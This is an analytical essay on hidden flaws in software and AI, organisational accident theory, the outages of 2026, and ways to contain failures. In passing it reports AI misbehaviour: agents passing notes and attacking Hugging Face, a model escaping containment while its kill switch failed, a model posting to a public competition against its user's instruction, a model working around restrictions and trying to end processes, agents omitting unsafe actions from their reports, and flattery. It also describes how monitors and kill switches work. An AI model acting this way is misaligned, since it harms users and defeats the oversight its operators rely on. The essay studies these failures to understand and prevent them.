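| "Goblin" habit in ChatGPT | By November 2025 | By March 2026 | OpenAI traced a rise in the word's use | Odd wording, passed to a later model |
| OpenAI's agents passing notes | By May 2026 | Seen in May, understood in July 2026 | Security alerts | Helped agents attack Hugging Face |
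| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | About a month later | Users complained | Worse answers |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Users' reactions | Encouraged impulsive actions |
| Reversed reward at OpenAI | One night in 2019 | When staff woke up | Staff read the output | Sexually explicit text |
| Missing training data for Claude Opus 4 | Before May 2025 | Before release | Anthropic's own tests | Early versions followed harmful instructions |

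The delays are shortest where the flaw affected most of what people saw. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery without a special test. The misrouting bug took longer to find because at first it affected fewer than 1 percent of requests, and a person who got one poor answer could easily blame chance. MMLU has the longest delay in the table, even though its questions were public. People used it to test models, and few checked the answer key.

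Nine cases are too few to support an average. The companies also chose which of their own mistakes to describe, and may have left out embarrassing ones. Developers replace language models quickly, so if a flaw would take three years to surface but the model is retired after one, nobody will record the delay. KataGo is unusual because people kept using and improving the same program for years.

### How long software flaws last

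Flaws in ordinary software are much better documented, because developers keep every past version of their code and can often work out when a flaw entered. The Heartbleed flaw reached users in March 2012, in a new release of the encryption software OpenSSL. A feature in that release let one computer check whether another was still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender stated the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords. Two years of normal use did not reveal the flaw, because normal programs stated the length correctly. Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon then found it independently within a short time of each other, and it became public in April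 2014.

A flaw that became public in November 2026 had lasted more than five times as long. *CVE-2026-99288 NoisyTCP* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the bug had been in the Linux code that handles internet connections since October 2015. It lets a stranger crash a server by sending specially made traffic. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim crashed common web server programs on their default settings within seconds to minutes. An attacker cannot use the bug to read or change data, but a crash takes down every website on the machine.

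Security flaws often stay in open-source software for years. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 3,000 flaws in 682 projects and found that a third had been in the code for over three years before anyone fixed them. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) found an average lifetime of about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to about seven in OpenSSL. These figures are higher than earlier ones partly because the 2022 study tried to estimate the true lifetime, while earlier studies had mostly estimated a minimum.

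Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. If the average is m years, the share of flaws that last longer than t years is then

e^(−t/m)

If flaw lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with an average of four years, about 6 percent of flaws would last 11 years or more, so the Linux bug is unusual but not extremely rare. With OpenSSL's average of seven years, people would find only a quarter of flaws within two years, so they found Heartbleed rather quickly by that standard. An exponential distribution also implies that a flaw that has survived for ten years is just as likely to surface in the next year as one that is a month old.

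These studies can count only the flaws that people have found. Suppose programmers introduce 100 flaws on the same day. Half take an average of two years to find, and the other half take an average of 50. After five years, people will have found about 51 flaws, nearly all of the easy kind, with an average delay of 1.6 years. The true average for all 100 is 26 years. Researchers could not detect the difference from the 51 alone, because the 49 flaws that would raise the average are missing. Published lifetimes are therefore probably too short, and nobody can say by how much.

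### AI and the search for old flaws

Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that the most advanced AI models found thousands of software flaws within a few months. Such searches mainly shorten the third kind of delay, in which nobody had looked in the right way. A person might have discovered Heartbleed on any day of those two years by asking what happens if the sender gives a false length. Few people have time to check every line of an old program this way, but an AI agent can continue for as long as someone pays for the computation.

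Faster discovery will probably raise the average age of newly found flaws for a while. When a model finds a flaw from 2015, it adds an 11-year delay to the record, even though finding the flaw is better than leaving it hidden. A rising average could mean that security is getting worse or that people are finding more of the old flaws.

AI gives less help with flaws that depend on how an organisation runs its software. For example, the defect behind Microsoft's outage was specific to a configuration that the email service used, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). The standard version of Windows did not contain the defect, so outsiders searching that version for bugs could not have found it.

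Attackers can use the same models. A published repair also shows them where the flaw is before many operators have installed it. For the Linux bug, working attack code was public by 17 November. Operators therefore have good reason to hurry to install repairs, but several officials blamed that hurry for what happened the same month.

### The outages of November 2026

Within six days in November, a series of important American systems failed. Their operators and the US government gave these explanations:

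| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email service | A defect from July, extra traffic and reduced capacity |
| 13 November | A Federal Aviation Administration network; more than 12,000 flights cancelled | A router problem and a flood of traffic on old equipment |
| 16 November | Some services at the bank JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines software for pilots; fewer than 150 flights affected | An unspecified technology problem |
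| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patching |

Some of Apple's services also failed on 17 November. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack in any of these cases. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter* that Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity expert, nevertheless warned of a "vulnpocalypse".

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had caused outages, including the one at the NSA (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). He blamed the other failures on companies patching at a much larger scale than before. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued more generally that organisations are patching so fast that they have less time to test each change, which raises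 the risk of failure, especially on old equipment (Silverman, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*).

Other experts doubt that AI had much to do with the outages. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), the engineer Liz Fong-Jones says the outages were cascading failures of a kind that is decades old and have very little in common. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, points out that people see patterns in coincidences. David Woods, who studies the engineering of complex systems, blames organisations for cutting tests and safeguards to make systems faster and cheaper. Such cuts would make failures more likely with or without AI.

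The case for blaming hurried patching is strongest for the NSA, where Clayton was in a good position to know, though the agency has published no details that outsiders could check. The case is weak for Microsoft, because the patch that introduced the defect was made in July and so could not have resulted from haste in November. The aviation failure involved a router and old equipment, and Chase blamed a software bug, which could have had almost any cause. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) supports the patching theory and notes that the explanations included a network upgrade and a software release. Either can go wrong, but neither is necessarily a security patch.

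The number of outages was not unusual either. Walker writes that Downdetector, which collects user complaints, received nearly six million problem reports from American users in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Three outages falling at random in 30 days have a 14 percent chance of all landing within seven days of one another, so a bad week like this could easily happen without a common cause.

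None of this refutes Smith's general point. Li and Paxson found that nearly 5 percent of security fixes harmed the software they were meant to protect, and that was before AI increased the pace. At that rate, a company that installs 1,000 fixes a year would get about 50 harmful ones. If it installed 3,000 and tested each one just as carefully, it would get about 150. Most would cause minor trouble. Hurried patching therefore probably raises the risk of outages, but it explains at most a small part of what happened that week.

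Even a correct patch can contribute to an outage, because installing it often takes machines out of service. To remove the Linux bug, operators have to install a corrected version and restart each server. In the earlier example of ten servers with a hidden defect, restarting one at noon would overload the other nine. Planned maintenance had likewise reduced Microsoft's capacity before its outage. An operator can avoid this by restarting a few machines each night, when traffic is low, but the others stay open to attack until they are restarted.

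## Why known warnings go unheeded

As far as anyone knows, nobody had noticed KataGo's weakness with rings before an attacking program exploited it. By contrast, Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people usually know about the dangers well before a major disaster, but social, political and economic pressures keep them from acting. They see Chernobyl, Bhopal and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger this way, rather than as freak accidents. If the same is true of AI, better tests will help less than giving more power to the people who already know what is wrong.

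At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk staff found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. They then changed the assumptions in their risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

The AI examples fit the argument unevenly. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified that the company had ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on the mental health of teenage girls, which were a known warning. In the case of an American health-care algorithm, the developers had worried about bias but did not see that they would cause it by using patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

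Kroll and colleagues also accept that parts which each work correctly can combine in unforeseen ways, so they do not claim that people knew about every danger. They mainly criticise how AI companies work, describing companies that treat a good test score as proof of safety, reward staff for releases, and give safety reviewers no power to block one. They also object to holding people responsible for automation they cannot really control. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle after its software failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver.

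### How warnings lose their force

The sociologist Barry Turner, who studied British accident reports in the 1970s, called the time before a disaster its incubation period. An organisation starts with seemingly adequate beliefs about what could go wrong. People then miss, misread or explain away events that contradict those beliefs, until something triggers a disaster. One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh mining village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Heaps there had slid before, and a council engineer had written to the Coal Board in 1963 about the danger to the school, but the industry thought of danger as something found underground.

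Incubation differs from discovery delay in that the warning signs are already there. During a discovery delay, a latent flaw may show no sign for months, like the comma in the refund shop.

People can also notice a warning and get used to it. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger disaster, called this the normalisation of deviance. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. Engineers investigated, concluded that the seals still had a safety margin, and accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. They did the same when later flights brought more damage. Each time they compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, so the amount they would accept kept growing without anyone having to break a rule.

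On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. A booster seal failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Sometimes a warning never reaches the person who needs it. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. As at Three Mile Island, operators cut the emergency water because the pressurizer seemed to be filling up. Little harm resulted because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and someone closed off the valve after about 20 minutes. In February 1978, an engineer at the company that had supplied both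 reactors wrote that the company should tell operators not to cut the water in this situation. It had still not sent them clear instructions when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

*Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, describes a deadlier example. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored a tenth slightly inaccurately, so after 100 hours its clock was off by about a third of a second, long enough for an incoming missile to travel more than 500 metres. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for that long without restarting it. The knowledge needed to recognise the danger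 was split between these specialists, who knew about the error, and the battery's crew, who knew how long the computer had been on.

Past success makes known warnings easier to ignore. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 percent per flight. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, found that some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000.

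The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Its maker had reused software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which seemed to work well. That record was misleading. The old software contained one of the same dangerous errors, but the Therac-20 also had hardware that blocked overdoses, so the error only blew a fuse. The Therac-25 left that protection to software.

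After a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed a patient in 1985, its manufacturer could not reproduce the fault. The company guessed that a switch was to blame, changed the design and told users that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. More overdoses followed, and when a hospital in Texas reported one, the company's engineers replied that the machine could not overdose a patient. A physicist and an operator at the hospital eventually reproduced the error by editing the treatment settings quickly. The software of the earlier Therac-20 had similar faults, but hardware interlocks kept them from harming patients. An AI model that has run safely for a year behind a filter may also owe its record to the filter, so a developer who removes the filter should not rely on that record.

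### Whether good organisations can prevent accidents

Perrow doubted that a company could avoid accidents just by listening well to warnings, because he thought that complex, tightly coupled systems would produce accidents however well people ran them. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers challenged that view by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the electricity grid. *Organizing for Reliability* describes their interest in groups that could not learn by trial and error, because "the first error was the last trial".

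These researchers called such groups high-reliability organisations and found that they shared certain habits. Dietterich (2018) summarises these habits in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. Staff study every mistake and near miss, and treat a long spell without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for an odd event before settling on one. A small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing, and teams practise improvising. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

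The last habit partly solves Perrow's problem, which is that complexity requires local decisions but tight coupling requires central ones. A high-reliability organisation switches between the two. For example, an aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, but a junior sailor who sees a loose tool on the deck can stop a landing.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, although the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, a record that seemed to support the high-reliability researchers. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters into the air.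 An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. Sagan also found that military organisations often hid or played down such events, which kept them from learning. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte objected that his group had described how some organisations work and had never promised that good management could rule out accidents.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who had also investigated the Therac-25, thinks both schools went wrong. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, she, Dulac and colleagues criticise them for unclear concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, which can still be dangerous. For example, the refund shop's payment software worked as specified when it sent €4,990 to Cologne. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability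 Organizations*, add that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

Leveson also rejects Perrow's pessimism about safeguards. As Kroll and colleagues explain, she argues that an extra control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. The danger comes from controls that people add ad hoc and then forget as the system changes. Removing the hazard is better still, because it makes the system both safer and simpler. This is the most practical of the three positions, but it depends on a good model of the system, and nobody has one for the inside of a large neural network.

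### Dietterich's lessons for AI

Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy a risky AI system unless the people around it can work as a high-reliability organisation. At 15 public events, face recognition helped police in South Wales find 234 people with outstanding warrants, but 2,451 of its alarms, or 91 percent, were false. Officers with enough time could check each alarm, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not, so Dietterich doubts that any organisation could safely put the same software in body cameras.

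Other parts of the proposal are harder to accept. Dietterich wants AI systems to combine diverse models, but in later tests models from different companies often made the same mistakes. He also wants AI to monitor its human team for overconfidence and complacency, and to halt operations when it detects them. Perrow would have seen this as another safeguard that could fail in its own ways. The AI agents of 2026 are also poorly suited to a role that requires them to report their own errors, since those Jha and colleagues tested often left their unsafe actions out of their reports.

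### What evidence could settle the dispute

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory can both explain almost any outcome after the fact. If a plant runs for 30 years without an accident, high-reliability theorists can credit its habits, and normal accident theorists can say that its accident has not happened yet. If the plant then has an accident, high-reliability theorists can decide that it was never a high-reliability organisation. For a fair test, researchers would have to classify organisations by their habits, and their systems by complexity and coupling, before anyone knew the results.

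Serious accidents are too rare for researchers to tell from accident counts whether good habits make plants safer. Suppose ordinary plants average one serious accident every 1,000 years, and plants with good habits have half as many. If researchers watched 100 plants of each kind for ten years, they would expect one accident in the first group and half an accident in the second.

Near misses are more common than accidents, but organisations with good habits report more of them, so safer organisations could look worse. Researchers could plant the same harmless faults in every organisation, then count how many each organisation finds and how many it acts on. This would measure the habits more fairly, but it would not show whether they prevent the unforeseen combinations of faults that worried Perrow.

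The Dhahran case suggests that neither theory is enough. *Machine Failing* argues that it was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause and had a fix. It also argues that better habits within the Army would not have prevented it, because the failure lay between the soldiers and the contractor that wrote the software. Many businesses that use another company's AI model are in a similar position.

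### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to judge how likely different outcomes of a historical conflict had been. People who knew the result rated it as more likely than people who didn't, even when he told them to ignore that knowledge. An investigator reading old memos after a disaster similarly tends to overestimate how likely the disaster looked when they were written.

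The Challenger engineers' evidence looked much weaker on the night before the launch than it does now. They knew of seven flights with damaged seals. The coldest had launched at 53°F (12°C), but another had launched at 75°F (24°C), so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission that investigated the disaster later also looked at the flights without damage. All four flights below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. The engineers had the data for this comparison, but the comparison is much easier to think of once you know that cold led to the disaster.

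Investigators also tend to read only the files of projects that failed. Suppose ten of 1,000 projects end in disaster. Nine of those ten had each received a written warning, and so had 300 of the 990 that turned out fine. An investigator who studies only the ten disasters will find that people knew of the danger in 90 percent of them. But only nine of the 309 warnings, or about 3 percent, came before a disaster.

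Those warnings were still useful, because a project with a warning was about 20 times as likely to end in disaster as a project without one. Acting on all of them would have meant stopping 34 projects for each disaster prevented. That is worthwhile if stopping means a day of extra checks and the disaster would kill people, but it may not be if stopping means cancelling the project. Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons mostly from disasters, so their evidence supports the claim that someone usually knew about the problem, but not that the warning stood out.

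### Amazon's outages of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's shopping sites showed customers wrong delivery times. Three days later, a much larger outage cut orders on its North American sites by 99 percent. The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*, which draws on a press report about internal documents, puts the losses at about 120,000 orders in the first outage and 6.3 million in the second.

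The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" in recent months, and described safeguards for new uses of generative AI as "not yet fully established". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon may have been hiding an awkward fact or correcting a mistake.

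Amazon disputes much of the coverage. It says that only one of the outages under review involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. This is hard to accept in full, since the tool supplied the bad advice. This was probably the 2 March outage, because the internal documents list Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as a contributor to it.

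The rest of Amazon's account is easier to reconcile with the note. An engineer who writes code on an AI tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. Amazon's account also covered about a week of outages, while NDTV reports that the trend in the internal documents went back to the third quarter of 2025.

After an earlier incident, Amazon told reporters that it had no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that the company stood by this in March but gave no data that outsiders could check. Even a rising number of AI-related incidents would not prove Amazon wrong, because AI lets engineers make more changes. If AI-assisted changes made up 80 percent of all changes but caused 60 percent of incidents, each one would be less than half as risky as an ordinary change,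 and incidents could still rise.

The worst outage seems to have had little to do with AI. According to the internal documents, someone deployed a change on 5 March without following Amazon's formal documentation and approval process. The Mainstream also reports that some teams had relaxed or skipped a requirement for two people to review changes. This looks like normalisation of deviance, because skipping a review usually does no harm, which makes the next one easier to skip.

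A related warning had come in December, when a service that shows cloud customers their costs went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reports that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed badly configured access controls, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Both explanations can be true, since an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. A senior employee quoted by The Stack called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that the other outage affected its cloud business, but it did introduce mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

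After the March outages, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 important retail systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes stricter reviews, more documentation and automated reliability checks. Directors and vice-presidents also had to audit how their teams changed live code. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, which is compatible with the reset because it applies to critical changes whether or not AI was involved. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called the aim "controlled friction", which in Perrow's terms means loosening the coupling.

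Amazon's staff also need to feel able to report that a tool doesn't work. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) called measures such as the amount of AI use "deeply flawed" and warned against turning them into targets. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) points out that the same memo invites engineers to report where AI does not help, but that it also recommends looking for the teams that use AI least. An engineer who has found a problem with a tool could easily be on one of those teams.

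### Which AI flaws somebody knew about

Public reports allow a rough classification of the AI flaws described so far.

| Flaw | What people knew before it did harm or became public | Class |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's weakness with rings, until 2022 | Nothing, as far as researchers know | Unknown |
| OpenAI's reversed reward in 2019 | Nothing until staff woke up | Unknown |
| Bias in the health-care algorithm | Developers worried about bias but missed its source | Unknown |
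| Instagram's effects on teenage girls | Company researchers had studied them, according to Haugen | Known to someone |
| OpenAI's agents passing notes | One team and some security staff had seen the messages | Known to someone |
| Amazon's incomplete safeguards for AI tools | Staff had listed them in a briefing note | Known to someone |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Some testers felt that something was slightly off | Cannot be classified |
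| Compiler bug affecting Claude | Engineers had seen a symptom but not the cause | Cannot be classified |
| AI's share of the blame for Amazon's outages | The company and its internal documents differ | Cannot be classified |

The unknown flaws were all inside a model or its training, while the known ones mostly concerned how a company used or supervised its AI. Kroll and colleagues are therefore probably right about many organisational failures, but their argument does not extend well to flaws like KataGo's. Nine cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the sorting depends on written records. A security alert or a briefing note can show years later that somebody knew, but an engineer's private doubt about a model usually goes unrecorded, so some of the flaws counted as unknown may have worried someone at the time.

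Incident databases do not solve this problem. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its public monitor, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code, but Amazon says such code played no part. A researcher counting such entries would record a known weakness in AI coding, even though public evidence suggests the largest outage came from a change that skipped the normal approval process.

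## Keeping failures small

After its March outages, Amazon slowed its engineers down to give people time to catch bad changes. Operators can also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. In the refund shop, a €500 limit on payments would have blocked the €4,990 refund for the lamp, even though nobody had anticipated the problem with commas.

| Measure | What it interrupts | What it costs | How it can fail |
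|---|---|---|---|
| Separating systems | Spread from one part to another | Spare capacity in each part | The parts share something that nobody recorded |
| Limits on an agent's permissions and spending | The size of a single failure | Unusual work has to wait for a person | Many permitted actions add up to a harmful one |
| Rate limits | The speed of spread | Slower service at busy times | Nobody looks during the time gained |
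| Automatic stops | A cascade already under way | False alarms halt useful work | The stop breaks, or covers only part of the system |
| Reversible actions | Lasting harm | A delay before anything is final | Other people have already acted on the result |
| Rehearsed rollback | A failure that would otherwise continue | Old versions to keep, and time to practise | No sound version exists |

### Barriers and limits

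Separation can save part of a system from a severe failure but make smaller failures more common. When the ten servers, which each freeze above 85 units of work, share 800 units, one broken server brings down all ten. Splitting them into two independent groups of five would save half. At 700 units, the ten together can lose one server safely, but a separate group of five would carry 350 units, and after losing one server the other four would have 87.5 each and freeze. Adding a sixth server to each group would let it survive the loss of one server at either load, but would require 20 percent more equipment.

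Barriers between systems also fail when the systems turn out to share a part. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI installed a faulty change on a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*, the cluster also managed some of the work behind its public products. Error rates rose for about 20 minutes in one model and about 35 minutes in ChatGPT's search, until engineers restored the old code.

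A check on messages can serve as a barrier between AI agents. Xie and colleagues built software that traces claims from agent to agent and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. It kept the error out of the final state in at least 89 percent of runs.

Limits on permissions and spending work even if the agent behaves badly, but they are crude. The comma flaw multiplied prices by 100, so a limit of €500 per refund would still have let the shop refund €450 for a €4.50 cable. A daily limit on total refunds would reduce the losses, but once the shop reached it, customers with genuine claims would have to wait. In the first week of January, the shop could reach the limit without any error.

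An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI saw this in a model built to work alone for long periods, and responded with a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first version of these safeguards as deliberately conservative. The company has since tuned them to interrupt less, which is hard to do without missing more problems.

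Rate limits slow a cascade, which gives people more time to notice it. If each failure causes R more and each round takes g hours, the latest round after D hours contains about R^(D/g) failures. If R is 2 and each round takes an hour, the latest round after ten hours contains about 1,000 failures. If a rate limit stretches each round to five hours, it contains four. The limit has not lowered R, so the latest round still reaches about 1,000 failures if nobody looks for 50 hours. Clients can also retry refused requests, which adds to the load.

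Some actions cannot be undone. An internal OpenAI model entered its results in a public programming competition, although its user had asked it to post them only on Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other people had already seen the method. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by an Anthropic model. The information was harmless, but dangerous information would have been just as hard to withdraw.

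Rollback has a similar weakness. If the refund shop restored an older drafting model, the inflated refunds would still be among its examples, so the shop would also have to restore an earlier version of the examples. Practising a rollback is the best way to discover such gaps before an emergency. A rollback can also bring back old security flaws, and it does little to fix a defect present from the start.

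### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program's target was to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier large sale that took price and time into account, the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

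Tying sales to trading volume created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. Each trade counted as volume, so the program sold faster. The market looked busy even though few people were willing to buy and hold. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

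The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

The selling program kept running until 2:51, so it sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, at more than twice its earlier pace, while the price was rising. The pause therefore seems to have worked by bringing back buyers and interrupting the rush to trade first. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, gives much the same explanation, though it had an interest in praising its own safeguard. We can't tell from one recovery what would have happened without the pause, but the timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

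The pause covered the E-mini but not the shares of individual companies, where a second shortage of buyers was developing. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. This undid much of the harm, but a trader who had bought shares at a crash price and resold them near the normal price could lose the purchase and still owe the shares.

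In June 2010 regulators approved a rule to close this gap. If a stock moved 10 percent within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues also favour short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. They found that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it.

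A pause helps most when the speed of trading itself causes the trouble. If a war had started that afternoon, buyers would have had the same reason to stay away five seconds later. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

### Stopping AI agents

An automatic stop can fail when it is needed. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot reports that the kill switch failed (*OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch*, 2026). Stan reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours after reaching the internet (*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026).

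OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for stopping research jobs, and reports that halting a model's output takes no more than 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. The decision itself can take much longer. Under rules published in August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. Staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A response within an hour might have limited the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took nearly 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers, but it would have been far too slow for the flash crash.

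日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now runs training offline, and that work stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Control Room also stops the models' output if it breaks down. This is the safer choice because agents cannot keep running when the stop mechanism is broken. But every research job that runs a model depends on Control Room, so one fault could halt them all.

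### What a staged rollout can catch

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to gradually larger groups and checks for trouble before each increase. If a flaw appears on average once in 100,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is about

1 − e^(−n/100,000)

| Uses so far | Chance that the flaw has appeared | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
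| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1 million | 99.995% | 10 |

A service with 100 million uses a day would have about 1,000 of these failures on the first day if it released the flawed system to everyone. Stopping to check after a million uses would cut that to about ten.

The developer also has to recognise the failures. If users report only one in 100 of them, the chance of hearing about the flaw within a million uses falls to 9.5 percent, the same as for 10,000 uses with perfect reporting. A wrong refund in the customer's favour could easily go unreported.

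A staged release can also miss harms that are slow to appear. If a developer expands a release every week and reaches everyone within a month, but the harm takes six months to show, every check during the rollout will find nothing, however many people are in each group. Longer stages would help, as would keeping some users on the old version for a year so that researchers could compare the two groups. The early users also have to resemble the later ones, since a rollout only among American customers would not have revealed the refund shop's problem with the comma.

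A limited release of its long-running model let OpenAI find failures that its tests had missed. Staff used the model under monitoring, and the failures arose because it kept trying to get round restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added safeguards. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every process it was permitted to end on a machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out.

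OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day its staff found Hugging Face credentials in other agents' files. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That may well be true of the internal release, but the attack on Hugging Face came from tests of the models' hacking ability, and a careful rollout does not protect against failures in testing before its first stage.

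### Limited and withheld releases in 2026

Developers can also restrict a model because they already know it could be dangerous. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Willison (2026) describes the purpose as giving the whole software industry time to prepare.

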